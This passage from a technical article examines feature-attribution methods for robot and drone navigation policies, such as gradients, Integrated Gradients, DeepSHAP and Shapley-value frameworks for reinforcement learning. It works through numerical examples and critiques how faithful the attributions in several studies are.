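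Saturation is likely in a speed controller because motors have a top speed. The original TD3 code, which CleanRL's *Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3)* reproduces, keeps commands within the limits by passing them through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. Remman and Lekkas's robot has the same kind of output. With walls on either side and the goal ahead, its policy commanded 96.4% of top speed, where tanh is only about 7% as steep as in the middle of the range.

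This final flattening shrinks all 15 slopes by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. The stretching step then hides the shrinkage, so an object can appear bright even when it barely affects the robot's action. Flattening inside the network is a bigger problem because it can wipe out the slope for one input and leave the others intact. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found such flattening in Inception, a large image classifier. The researchers gradually brightened images from black and recorded the network's outputs. For most images, the outputs had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness, and the intermediate layers levelled off too. The standard building blocks of a small lidar policy make the same flattening possible, but the Inception result doesn't show how often it happens there.

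Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients, one of the methods in the randomisation tests on image classifiers, to repair this fault. It compares the actual input x with a baseline input x′, a reference point that stands for the absence of whatever the attribution is meant to explain. The method averages the slope along a straight line between the two and multiplies it by the distance covered:

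IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The input therefore gets credit for the whole change in output. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at x′.

Lidar readings have no obvious baseline, though, just as a blanked-out sector has no neutral reading. If every baseline reading were set to the 6 m detection range, the attributions would add up to the total effect of the furniture on the speed. A baseline of zeros can rank the same objects differently. Vanilla Gradient needs no baseline, but it only measures how small changes in the readings affect the speed.

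Raw gradients can also be noisy. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) found the gradient maps of ordinary game-playing policies hard to interpret, and trained new policies to produce cleaner ones. Noise is harder to recognize when gradients are projected onto objects than when they are shown over an image, because an erratic score on a lidar ray appears as a highlighted object, such as a chair.

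### Ranking furniture in virtual reality

De Heuvel and colleagues tested the display on 24 people under four conditions: the outlines alone, the lidar rays alone, both together, and neither. The lidar display drew the robot's 360 rays in the room and turned them from green to red where they hit something. Each participant saw 12 scenes in each condition, 48 in total, and no two participants had the conditions in the same order.

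In each scene the robot drove for three seconds among five obstacles and stopped. The display stayed on for another second, and the participant then ranked the five objects by their importance to the robot. After each set of 12 scenes, participants answered eight questions about their impressions, each on a seven-point scale.

The researchers scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of objects that two rankings put in the same order:

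τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it averages 0 for random guesses. Participants reached 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them. Five objects form ten pairs, so if there are no ties, these figures correspond to about 7.6 and 7.1 pairs in the right order. The improvement was statistically significant but small, at about half a pair per scene.

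A score of 0.52 is surprisingly low for people who had just seen the answer drawn around the objects. One likely cause is that in many scenes a few rays' scores made up most of the total, which would leave several objects with outlines too thin to compare. The participants also saw the robot's final position for only a second.

Neither display had a significant effect on trust. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers hoped for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the robot performs. Testing for that requires comparing people's trust in a good robot and a bad one, but the same policy drove the robot throughout. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Ratings of plausibility rose significantly with the lidar display, which showed what the robot could sense but not how it used the information. They did not rise significantly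 with the outlines, which showed which objects supposedly mattered.

### The answer key came from the explanation

De Heuvel and colleagues judged participants' rankings of the five objects against a ranking taken from the attribution scores, which also set the width of the outlines. A participant who read the outlines perfectly would therefore have scored 1 whether or not the robot's speed depended on those objects.

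If the software had given each object an outline of random width, and the researchers had used those widths as the answer key, participants who saw the outlines could still have read off the order. Those who didn't see them could only have guessed, and would have scored zero on average, so the measured benefit of the display might well have been larger than 0.10.

The result is therefore evidence that the display communicates the scores, which fits the paper's stated aim of evaluating how well existing methods work inside a virtual-reality interface. It is not evidence that participants understood the robot better, although the paper calls the outcome improved "objective understanding". The score of 0.42 without outlines means that people who had never seen the attributions roughly agreed with them, presumably because they also judged that nearby objects on the way to the goal mattered most.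 This agreement makes the attributions plausible, but it is not evidence that they are faithful.

### Removing one object at a time

Measuring each object's influence independently of the explanation would require testing the robot's behaviour. This takes little computation in a simulator. When the robot stops, an experimenter deletes one of the five objects, keeps the robot and the goal in place, and recasts the 360 rays to detect whatever stood behind the object. The network then computes new speeds from the new readings. Because the policy is deterministic, any difference from the original speeds is due to the missing object. Five deletions in each of 48 scenes take 240 runs of a small network.

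Ranking the objects by the change in forward speed would provide the missing reference ranking, which could then be compared with the ranking from the outlines using Kendall's tau. If the two largely agreed, the participants' improvement would reflect knowledge about the robot rather than a false belief learned from the outlines. The same runs would also show whether each object slowed the robot or sped it up and how it affected the steering, which is much of the information the display omits.

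Self-driving car researchers have used this kind of test for years. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) ran a learned driving model through 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and 20 with and without other vehicles, while holding other conditions constant. The model behaved correctly in all of them, which supported the claim that it stopped because of the signs and the vehicles.

Deleting one object at a time can miss a cause, just as blanking out one sector missed the wide box that spanned two. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) gives the example of a driver waiting behind another car at a red light. If that car vanishes, the driver may stay put because the light is still red. The experimenter should therefore also delete pairs of objects.

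The size of a change also has to be compared with a reference. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a driving model cites as its reason, reruns the model, and reports the change in its path relative to the change from blanking the cameras. For the lidar robot, the reference could be the effect of deleting all five objects at once. This would distinguish an object responsible for most of a tiny effect from one responsible for most of a large effect, a difference the outlines don't show.

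Ranking objects by distance alone would be a useful baseline for the gradient outlines. If the outlines predicted the effects of deleting objects no better than distance did, the gradient would add nothing useful to the display. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026) gives an example where distance would not be enough. A library robot has a chair and a cabinet directly in its way, and opening the cabinet would clear a route to the bookshelf. Both objects are close, but the robot only needs to mention the cabinet when it asks for help.

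A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so moving each object by 5 cm would be a fairer test than deleting it. Outlines that passed this test but failed the deletion test would still be usable with an accurate caption, such as "small movements of this object would change the robot's speed". The caption would be necessary because few visitors would interpret a glowing chair that way without it.

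Both tests compare commands at a single instant, which can reveal little about the robot's whole route, as a trial with the real TurtleBot3 showed. Remman and Lekkas had added the second box hoping to trick the robot into crashing. The robot drove forward at first, as their calculation had predicted, but then edged back and forth, turned right and went round both boxes. To find out whether a chair explains the robot's route, an experimenter has to let the simulation continue, with and without the chair, and compare the two paths.

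## A drone that explains its commands with Shapley values

If two obstacles both keep a robot slow, deleting either one may change almost nothing, and the gradient may highlight only the nearer one. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem of dividing credit among players who earn a payoff together. Researchers now use his formula to divide a network's output among its input features. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Aouf and Song, 2020) applies it to a drone. The software describes each command in a few words and gives a cause, such as the angle to the goal.

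### Two readings and a drop in speed

Suppose a robot's speed in metres per second equals the smaller of two range readings in metres. The readings are 1.0 m and 1.2 m, so the robot drives at 1.0 m/s. In the baseline input, both readings are 4 m, so the speed would be 4 m/s. Shapley values divide the drop of 3 m/s between the two readings.

Calculating them involves switching the readings from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. If the 1.0 m reading is switched first, the speed falls from 4 to 1.0, a change of −3.0, and switching the other reading has no further effect. If the 1.2 m reading is switched first, the speed falls from 4 to 1.2, a change of −2.8, and switching the 1.0 m reading then changes it by −0.2. The Shapley value of a reading is its average change over the two orders, which is −1.6 for the 1.0 m reading and −1.4 for the 1.2 m reading.

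With more features, the average runs over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The number of features is n, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley values add up to the actual output minus the baseline output, which here is 1.0 − 4 = −3.0.

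Other calculations on the same two readings give very different numbers:

| Question about the speed | 1.0 m reading | 1.2 m reading |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does it change when this reading changes slightly? (gradient) | 1 | 0 |
| How much does it rise if this reading alone goes back to 4 m? | 0.2 | 0 |
| How much of the drop from 4 m/s is due to this reading? (Shapley value, 4 m baseline) | −1.6 | −1.4 |
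| How much of the drop from 2 m/s is due to this reading? (Shapley value, 2 m baseline) | −0.6 | −0.4 |

All four rows are correct. Someone deciding whether to move the nearer obstacle needs the second row, because moving it would gain only 0.2 m/s. Someone who wonders why the robot is much slower than on an open floor needs the third, which shows that both obstacles are responsible. Integrated Gradients also accounts for the drop of 3 m/s, but it assigns all of it to the 1.0 m reading, because that reading is the smaller one at every point on the straight line from the baseline.

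Shapley values also correctly handle the wide box that spans two lidar sectors. Blanking out either sector alone doesn't change the braking, but each sector's Shapley value is half of the total braking.

### What replaces a missing feature

*ReShap* uses averages instead of a fixed baseline to avoid giving the policy unfamiliar inputs. To calculate the output when only some features are known, it averages the policy's output over the states the policy visits in which those features have their actual values. However, a feature can then receive credit merely because it is correlated with another one.

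Shapley values can credit an input that the policy ignores if they are calculated from the average command given the known features. The invented robot that turns at half the goal bearing ignores the obstacle, but in its training runs the obstacle was always directly opposite the goal, so the direction of either one is enough to work out the command. If left and right turns were equally common, the average command with nothing known is zero. With the goal 40 degrees to the right, knowing either direction gives the full 20 degrees a second, so the goal and the obstacle each receive a Shapley value of 10. Replacing unknown features with a fixed baseline of zero bearing gives the correct values for this policy, 20 for the goal and zero for the obstacle.

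A third option is to use many baselines. *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (2025) does this for a drone policy that decides when to switch between mobile-phone cells, with baselines sampled from the simulator. If half the baselines for the two-reading robot had both readings at 4 m and half had both at 2 m, the Shapley values would be −1.1 and −0.9, and would explain why the robot is slower than its average of 3 m/s over those baselines.

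LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the outputs, usually giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how LIME generates the copies. If it changes each of the two readings by less than 0.1 m, the 1.0 m reading is always the smaller, so the coefficients are 1 and 0, like the gradient. If it draws both readings evenly from 0 to 4 m and weights all copies equally, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5. Kernel SHAP, which Saulières describes as based on LIME, also fits a linear formula, but weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

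### A fast approximation

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the network on every subset of the input features, which for the lidar robot's 17 inputs means 131,072 runs for one decision. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of faster approximations. The drone study by He and colleagues used a version called DeepSHAP, which needs only one backward pass through the network.

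DeepSHAP compares each unit's value under the actual input with its value under the baseline. For a ReLU, it divides the change in output by the change in input and uses the ratio in place of the slope. If a ReLU's input goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 under the actual input, its output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 even though the slope at −1 is zero. DeepSHAP then multiplies the ratios along each path back to the inputs. He et al. preferred this to gradients because gradients can miss an input whose effect has levelled off.

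However, the approximation can be poor. A network can compute the smaller of two readings as

d₁ − ReLU(d₁ − d₂)

The ReLU outputs zero when the readings are 1.0 m and 1.2 m, and also at the baseline, where both are 4 m. Its ratio is therefore zero, and the whole −3.0 goes to the first reading, whereas the exact values are −1.6 and −1.4. Another DeepSHAP rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately and gives the exact values in this example. He and colleagues describe both rules but do not say which they used, so it is unclear how close their numbers are to true Shapley values.

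### From a depth image to a sentence

The drone's network receives a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance, and six numbers that He and colleagues call state features. These are the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, the angle between the drone's heading and the direction of the goal, and the drone's forward speed, vertical speed and turning rate. Ten times a second, the network outputs three commands: a forward speed, a vertical speed and a turning rate.

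Lei He and colleagues trained the drone with TD3, the same algorithm as for the lidar robot, in a simulated area 200 m square with scattered stones. Every flight started at the centre, with the goal somewhere on a circle 70 m away. After 200,000 training steps, the drone reached the goal in about 75% of test flights, according to the 2020 preprint. The journal version, He, Aouf and Song (2021), *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning*, gives about 80%. Each evaluation during training used only ten flights, so the difference means little.

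A sentence cannot list thousands of pixels, so the explanation uses quantities from deeper in the network. Convolutional layers turn the depth image into a set of activation maps, each showing how strongly one visual pattern occurs at each place in the image. The network averages each map into a single number, called an image feature. The image features and the six state features then enter the final layers, and DeepSHAP gives each feature a value for each command.

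The software presents these values as a heat map over the depth image and as text. To make the heat map, it multiplies each activation map by the Shapley value of its feature and adds up the results. For the text, it compares each command with a reference command, the network's output for the baseline input. It describes a forward speed close to the reference as maintaining speed, a lower one as "slow down" and a higher one as "speed up". It then gives the two features with the highest attributions as the reason.

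The heat map is easy to misread. The final layers receive only the average of each activation map, so they have no direct information about where in the image a pattern appeared. The heat map also shows all of a feature's current activity, while the Shapley value depends on how that activity differs from the baseline. If the ground activates a feature strongly in both the current and baseline images and a stone adds a little more in the current one, the heat map will be brightest over the ground, even though the stone caused the change from the baseline.

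### Slower than what?

For their baseline, He and colleagues chose a drone that has just taken off. It is stationary, 70 m from the goal and pointing straight at it, with no obstacles in the depth image. For this input the network commands a forward speed of 3.71 m/s, almost no vertical speed, and a turn to the right at 4.15 degrees a second. There is no obvious reason for the turn, and the Shapley values cannot explain it because they only divide up differences from the baseline command.

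He et al. describe three moments in a simulated flight. At step 0, the software reports that the drone should slow down, keep its altitude and turn right, and it attributes both the lower speed and the turn to the angle to the goal. The turn makes sense because the drone was not yet facing the goal.

In the software's explanations, "slow down" means that the commanded speed was below the reference command of 3.71 m/s. This is a strange description at the start of a flight because, according to He and colleagues, a drone that has just taken off has no velocity, so it cannot slow down. A command of 2 m/s would make it accelerate, yet the software would label the command "slow down" if it counted as clearly below the reference. The preprint describes the reference command itself, also from a standstill, as speeding up. "Slow down" compares the command with the reference, while "speeding up"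 compares it with the drone's current speed, and the explanation doesn't tell the reader which comparison it makes.

The attribution may still be correct. The policy could sensibly command less than 3.71 m/s because the goal is off to one side, and "It is starting more slowly because it has to turn towards the goal" would describe that well. To explain a real deceleration, the software could use the input from a moment earlier as the baseline. The Shapley values would then add up to the change in the speed command since that moment, which is closer to what most people mean by slowing down.

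### Image features named by eye

At step 53 the drone was close to a stone. The software described the drone's action as "slow down, climb and turn right" and gave the image features as the main cause. At step 89 the description was the same except that the drone turned left, and the software again gave the image features as the main cause.

To find out what the image features responded to, He and colleagues looked at the activation maps from these two steps. They interpreted feature 8 as the left and right edges of the stone and said it contributed most to the lower speed. Feature 7 covered the stone and some of the ground, and contributed to the climb. Feature 4 seemed to be the stone's right edge with free space behind it, and led to the right turn.

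This is a neat account of how the drone avoids a stone, but the feature names are based on maps from two moments. Feature 4 might respond to any boundary between near and far objects, or to free space alone. The experimenters could have tested this in the simulator by moving the stone until its right edge was out of view. If feature 4 then dropped and the right turn weakened, the name would have some support. They could also have checked whether the feature was high whenever a right edge was visible in other flights.

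### The ranking over 2,858 steps

He and colleagues also collected the attributions from 20 flights (2,858 steps) and ranked the features by their average attribution for each command. Image features 8 and 2 ranked highest for forward speed, followed by the drone's current forward speed. The horizontal distance to the goal ranked highest for vertical speed, and the angle to the goal ranked highest for turning. In the preprint's plots, the attribution of the angle rises with the angle, as expected if the drone turns towards the goal. The attribution of the turning rate falls as that rate rises, which suggests that the policy reduces a turn already under way.

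The distance to the goal matters most for climbing, which is odd because a drone has no clear reason to fly higher or lower as it nears its destination. The baseline may partly explain this. It sets the distance to 70 m, the value at take-off, and the actual distance moves further from 70 m during the flight. Over a steady flight from 70 m to the goal, the distance differs from this baseline by 35 m on average. With a baseline of 35 m, the average difference would be 17.5 m. If the climb command changed by a fixed amount for every metre of distance, the feature's score would therefore halve, even though the policy had not changed.

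The opposite can happen to the vertical distance, whose baseline is zero. If the drone stays close to its target height, this feature will have low scores throughout, even if a small error in height would cause a strong correction. The ranking therefore depends on both how far each feature is from its baseline and how sensitive the policy is to it.

Averaging also hides rare but important moments. The angle to the goal ranks first for turning across all the flights, although the image features were the main cause of the turns at steps 53 and 89. A certifier who reads only the ranking could conclude that the drone steers mainly by the goal and miss how it steers near stones, where it is most likely to crash. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP with direct interventions on features inside a language model. It found that local attributions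 had some advantage in predicting the direction of an effect for individual inputs, but that averaging removed this advantage.

### A different network outdoors

For outdoor flights, He and colleagues trained a new network from scratch in another simulator, with trees instead of stones. They fixed the height at 5 m, which left two commands, and limited the forward speed to 1 m/s. The preprint reports a success rate of about 75% after training, and the journal version reports about 95%. The journal version also reports that the network reached the goal in 46 of 50 further simulated flights and four of five real ones. The preprint explains only the first network's commands, so its outdoor flights are evidence that the training method works on a real drone, but they do not test the explanations.

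The journal version adds explanations for three moments in a real flight around a large tree. The network commanded a left turn of 23.3 degrees per second at 10 seconds and one of 10.2 degrees per second at 11 seconds. The software attributed both turns mainly to the image features, and the heat map for the first highlighted the edge of the tree. At 12 seconds, the tree was out of view and the drone turned right, which the software attributed mainly to the angle to the goal. One would expect this sequence from a drone that avoids a tree and then heads for its goal again. This makes the explanations more plausible, but He and colleagues did not compare the flight with one without the tree.

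He and colleagues explained only the drone's steering, because its forward speed command was 1 m/s at all three moments, the same as the reference command. But a person near the tree might well ask why the drone did not slow down. The network's speed output was at its upper limit, and there was no difference from the baseline for the Shapley values to divide up. In a more extreme case from *ReShap*, an agent for the game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout the recorded games, so its attributions were negligible, even though anyone watching would want to know why it never did anything else.

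### Checking the attributions

He and colleagues did not test the faithfulness of their explanations in either version. Such a test has to measure the effect that the explanation is meant to describe. Deleting the stone at step 53 and running the network again would be useful, but the result need not match the Shapley values. In the two-reading example, resetting a single reading changes the speed by 0.2 or 0, while the Shapley values are −1.6 and −1.4.

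A quick way to check DeepSHAP's approximation is to calculate exact Shapley values for a simplified problem, in which all the image features together are one player and each of the six state features is its own player. Seven players form 128 subsets, so all 2,858 steps would take about 366,000 runs of the network. That would take less than two hours at 60 runs a second, the speed the retrained network reached on the drone's small onboard computer. If the exact values agreed with DeepSHAP's, grouped in the same way, the approximation would be sound. To establish that the stone caused the drone to turn right, the experimenters would still have to remove the stone and see whether the drone turned.

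The preprint admits that some explanations do not make sense and that the trained model is imperfect. The journal version omits this admission. Both versions call feature attribution "still pretty shallow", and the preprint adds that it doesn't explain how the network combines features. An explanation that makes no sense may accurately describe a bad policy or misdescribe a good one. An engineer cannot tell which without a test, and throwing out the strange explanations would leave only the plausible ones, whether or not they are accurate.

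Remman and Lekkas (2024) had to interpret similar results in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*. They calculated SHAP values for a simulated TurtleBot3 with lidar, grouped neighbouring laser points into clusters and coloured each cluster by its average value. The values often made sense, for instance when an obstacle on the left led to a right turn. In other cases the robot seemed to rely on readings whose relevance a person could not see. Remman and Lekkas suggest that the policy may have overfitted to its training map. If so, the strange values are a useful warning, and changing the parts of the map that produced those readings would alter the robot's commands even where those parts had no bearing on its route.

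SHAP values can also be useful without being faithful. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) describes a detector for tampered camera images. Small changes to the depth image reduced a simulated drone's completion rate from 97% to 35%. A network that monitored SHAP values from inside the drone's policy over ten time steps detected the attacks with 91% accuracy. The detector only needs the values to differ during an attack, so its accuracy doesn't show that they identify the causes of the drone's commands.

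Researchers have tested attributions more directly on other systems, with mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports that most of the apparent links between attributions and the effects of interventions disappeared after statistical correction. Agreement between attribution methods also did not predict whether they agreed with those effects. Similar explanations of the drone from DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients would therefore not be enough to show that either is faithful.

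*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tests attributions on robot policies that receive images and a verbal instruction. It removes the highest-ranked inputs, reruns the whole task from the same starting state, and measures how much the success rate falls. It also tries keeping only those inputs. Its rankings, which come from complete runs, did better on both tests than rankings based on the immediate change in the robot's action. However, in the deletion test they were not clearly better than rankings made by leaving out one input at a time, and keeping only the top inputs restored little of the success rate under any method. For the drone, a similar experiment would repeat the simulated flights with the angle to the goal fixed at zero, then with the image features fixed at their baseline values, and count how many flights still reached the goal.

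## Features that matter for the action, for performance and for predicted return

A feature can affect a policy's action without affecting its performance. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a self-driving car that follows the arrows on road signs. At the first junction the car follows the arrow right, but a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of the same length, so the arrow affects the turn but not the arrival time. At the second junction a wrong turn takes the car off the map, so the arrow affects both the turn and whether the car arrives.

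The drone's Shapley values describe only its commands, so they could give the angle to the goal a high score for a turn whether or not the turn helped the drone arrive. To address this, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced the SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). The 2025 paper extended it to measure separately how much a feature contributes to the action the agent chooses, the return it actually obtains, and the return that it or an observer predicts.

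### Three quantities to divide up

All three cases use the same Shapley formula but different characteristic functions. A characteristic function gives the value of the quantity being explained when the agent observes only some of the features. C denotes the set of observed features, and s_C denotes their values in state s.

For the action, Beechey and colleagues average the policy over all the states that match the known features:

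π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

Here π(a | s′) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s′. The weight p(s′ | s_C) is the share of time the agent spends in s′, counting only the moments when the known features have the values s_C. If the only known feature is a front reading of 1.5 m, the formula averages the robot's action probabilities over all the moments with that reading. For a robot with continuous speeds, the formula averages commanded speeds instead of probabilities.

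For performance, the characteristic function is the return the agent really obtains if it acts on the known features alone whenever it is in state s, and follows its normal policy everywhere else:

v_C(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π_C in s and π elsewhere]

For prediction, nobody acts differently. The formula averages the predicted return v̂ over the matching states:

v̂_C(s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) v̂(s′)

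### One square in a grid

One grid world in the 2025 paper is small enough to work through by hand. It has five squares and a goal, and the agent knows its position from two features, x and y. Squares 2, 3 and 4 form a column that leads north to the goal, and square 1 is west of square 2. The agent never visits the fifth square. It starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. It loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. The best policy goes east from square 1 and north from every other square, which gives a return of 6 from square 1 and 7 from square 2.

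Over many runs, the agent spends one seventh of its time in square 1 and two sevenths in each of the other three. An agent in square 1 without access to either coordinate therefore goes east with probability 1/7. Otherwise it moves north into a wall and loses a point. It needs seven attempts on average to get out, which cancels the return of 7 that it would collect from square 2, so its return is 0.

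If it knows y alone, it could be in square 1 or square 2, and square 2 is twice as likely. It goes east with a probability of 1/3, needs three attempts on average, and obtains 4. If it knows x alone, it must be in square 1, because all the other squares it visits are in the next column. Beechey and colleagues give the returns in the middle column of this table, and the last column follows from their definition if the predictions are accurate:

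| What the agent knows in square 1 | Probability of going east | Return obtained | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither coordinate | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both coordinates | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of x** | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| **Shapley value of y** | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

The x coordinate contributes eight times as much as y to the choice of action, but only twice as much to the return. Both contributions to the predicted return are negative because square 1 is the worst place the agent visits, and either coordinate indicates that the agent may be there. The x coordinate helped the agent despite its contribution of −1.19, since without it the agent would have kept walking into the wall.

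A feature can also reduce the return the agent actually obtains. In square 2, knowing only y makes the agent more likely to mistake its position for square 1 and go east. The Shapley values for the return obtained there are −0.17 for y and 0.33 for x.

The difference between performance (the return obtained) and predicted return matters because, as Beechey and colleagues report, several earlier studies of power grids and traffic signals applied SHAP to a value function. Their attributions therefore explain the predicted return. In noughts and crosses, every game between two perfect players ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and every square receives an attribution of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. In that position, attributions for performance correctly give the highest scores to the opponent's two marks.

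Attributions for predicted return sometimes match the agent's behaviour. In a game where the agent may re-roll either of two dice, a die had a negative attribution exactly when the best policy re-rolled it. A researcher who tested only that game might wrongly conclude that attributions for a value function explain actions in general.

People can also find a convincing reason for a wrong attribution, as the framework's own inventors did. In a simulated taxi task, the 2023 paper reported that the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to its return than x did. Its explanation was that a taxi that did not know y might try to pick up its passenger in the wrong place, which carries a heavy penalty. The 2025 paper reports that the researchers had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They had looked at only some of the terms in the Shapley average, and those terms fitted the wrong result well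 enough.

### What it means to remove a feature

The standard SHAP software replaces a missing feature with values from other moments, whether or not they fit the known values. In the grid, this can combine the x coordinate of square 1 with the y coordinate of square 4, giving a position the agent never occupies.

Suppose a lidar robot faces a wide box that gives a reading of 0.8 m in five neighbouring sectors. If the middle reading is replaced with a 6 m reading from another moment, the scan looks like a box with a deep slot, which the robot never encountered in training. Two networks that drive identically in every real room could therefore get different attributions just because they would respond differently to slotted boxes.

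Averaging over states the agent visits avoids this problem. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all policies that use only the known features, the resulting policy is also the closest imitation of the original, measured by squared error in the action probabilities. But this averaging can give credit to features the network doesn't use, as it did for the invented robot that turned towards its goal. The road signs also show a distance, which the car doesn't use, but on its route each arrow always appears with the same distance. The arrow and the distance therefore each receive 0.25 for the right turn. If the car chose at random whenever the arrow was hidden, the values would be 0.5 for the arrow and zero for the distance.

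Beechey and colleagues leave the choice between the two kinds of removal to the user, who has to understand the assumptions behind each. The equal split is wrong as an account of what causes the car's turns, because painting over the distance would not change any of them, but it does show which information is enough to predict the turns on this route. Anyone who wants to know what the network computes needs the causal account, and has to accept or separately check the network's responses to unfamiliar inputs.

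Neither kind of removal simulates a faulty sensor. If dirt covers part of a lidar, the robot runs the same network on false readings, rather than switching to the best imitation of its policy that the remaining readings allow. To find out how the robot copes with a dirty lidar, an engineer has to feed the network the readings a dirty lidar would produce.

Attributions conditioned on realistic states also depend on where the robot operates. In another building, different readings occur together, so the attributions change even if the network does not. The signed attributions for actions cannot simply be averaged into a global ranking. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's average over the states the agent visits is exactly zero, because the attributions measure departures from the average behaviour. Attributions for the return obtained don't generally cancel in this way. The 2023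 paper also defines a version that hides a feature in every state, not just one, and averages the effects on the return. In a five-square grid with the same best policy, this version gives 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

### The cost of realistic removal

An exact calculation requires averaging over all states for every subset of features. Beechey and colleagues did this for a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as the limit of what is feasible. The lidar robot has 17 inputs, and each can take any value in a range. The same exact scan may never occur twice, so someone would first have to build a model of which readings occur together, and that model's errors would carry over into the attributions.

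Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two additional neural networks to approximate Shapley values. The first receives a state in which a placeholder that never occurs naturally replaces each hidden feature, and is trained to reproduce the action probabilities that the policy gives when all the features are visible. States that differ only in their hidden features become identical inputs but can have different action probabilities, so the network's best output is the average of those probabilities, which is the quantity the Shapley formula requires. The second network learns to output the Shapley values for any state, and a final correction makes them add up to the right total.

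Attributions for the return obtained are harder to approximate because each combination of a state and a set of known features defines a slightly different policy, with its own return to estimate. Old driving records contain few moments when the robot acted on partial information, and recording more of them takes more runs. Beechey and Şimşek therefore train a single value network that takes the state in question and the set of known features as additional inputs.

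They prove that their networks for actions give exact values for every state the policy visits, provided the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Real training does not guarantee exact values. An engineer who uses this method relies on two more networks that nobody can interpret, and has to test them too, for example against exact values in a small problem.

### Does importance for actions predict lost performance?

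Most people who run SHAP on a policy calculate how much each feature matters for the policy's actions and hope that this also shows how much it matters for success. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does on six simulated control tasks, one with a moon lander and five with robots that swim, hop, walk or run as fast as they can.

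For each trained policy they calculated SHAP values in 1,000 states. They averaged the absolute values for each feature, so that positive and negative contributions did not cancel, and divided by the spread of the action concerned to make the robot's different motors comparable. They then blinded the policy to one feature at a time by fixing that feature at its average, and recorded the return over 100 runs. If importance tracks performance, the return left after removal should be lowest for the most important features, which would give a correlation close to −1:

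| Task | Features | Correlation between importance and remaining return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Four-legged ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The relationship is strong for the two simplest tasks, though each correlation is based on only eight features. For the ant and the half-cheetah, importance accounts for about 30% of the variation in return. In these two tasks, Engelhardt and colleagues found many cases where removing a less important feature lowered return more than removing a more important one.

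For the hopper, a robot with a single leg, removing any feature caused almost the same collapse. To find out why, the researchers trained new hoppers, each without one of the features. Most of these reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original. The exceptions were the hoppers trained without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's rotation speed. Most features were therefore not essential for hopping, but the original policy had come to depend on all of them.

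In recordings of the runs where removing a feature with low importance had ruined the return, the robot always fell over or left the range of positions that the simulator counts as healthy. SHAP importance measures how much a feature changes the commands on average, but a small change at the wrong moment can tip a robot over and leave it unable to earn reward for the rest of the run. In navigation, a small change can likewise cause a collision, so a low SHAP score for a rear sensor would be a poor reason to leave that sensor out. However, the six tasks contain no obstacles, so these correlations don't show how strong the relationship would be for a robot in a furnished room.

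Average return can hide the effect of removing a feature. Without the angle of its front segment, the swimmer did very well in some runs and came to a standstill in others. The policy still received the segment's rotation speed, but that speed is zero at both ends of a stroke, so the policy could not distinguish one end from the other. Removing several features together often caused a complete breakdown even when removing each one alone had done little harm, much as a robot facing the wide box that spans two lidar sectors keeps braking until both readings are removed.

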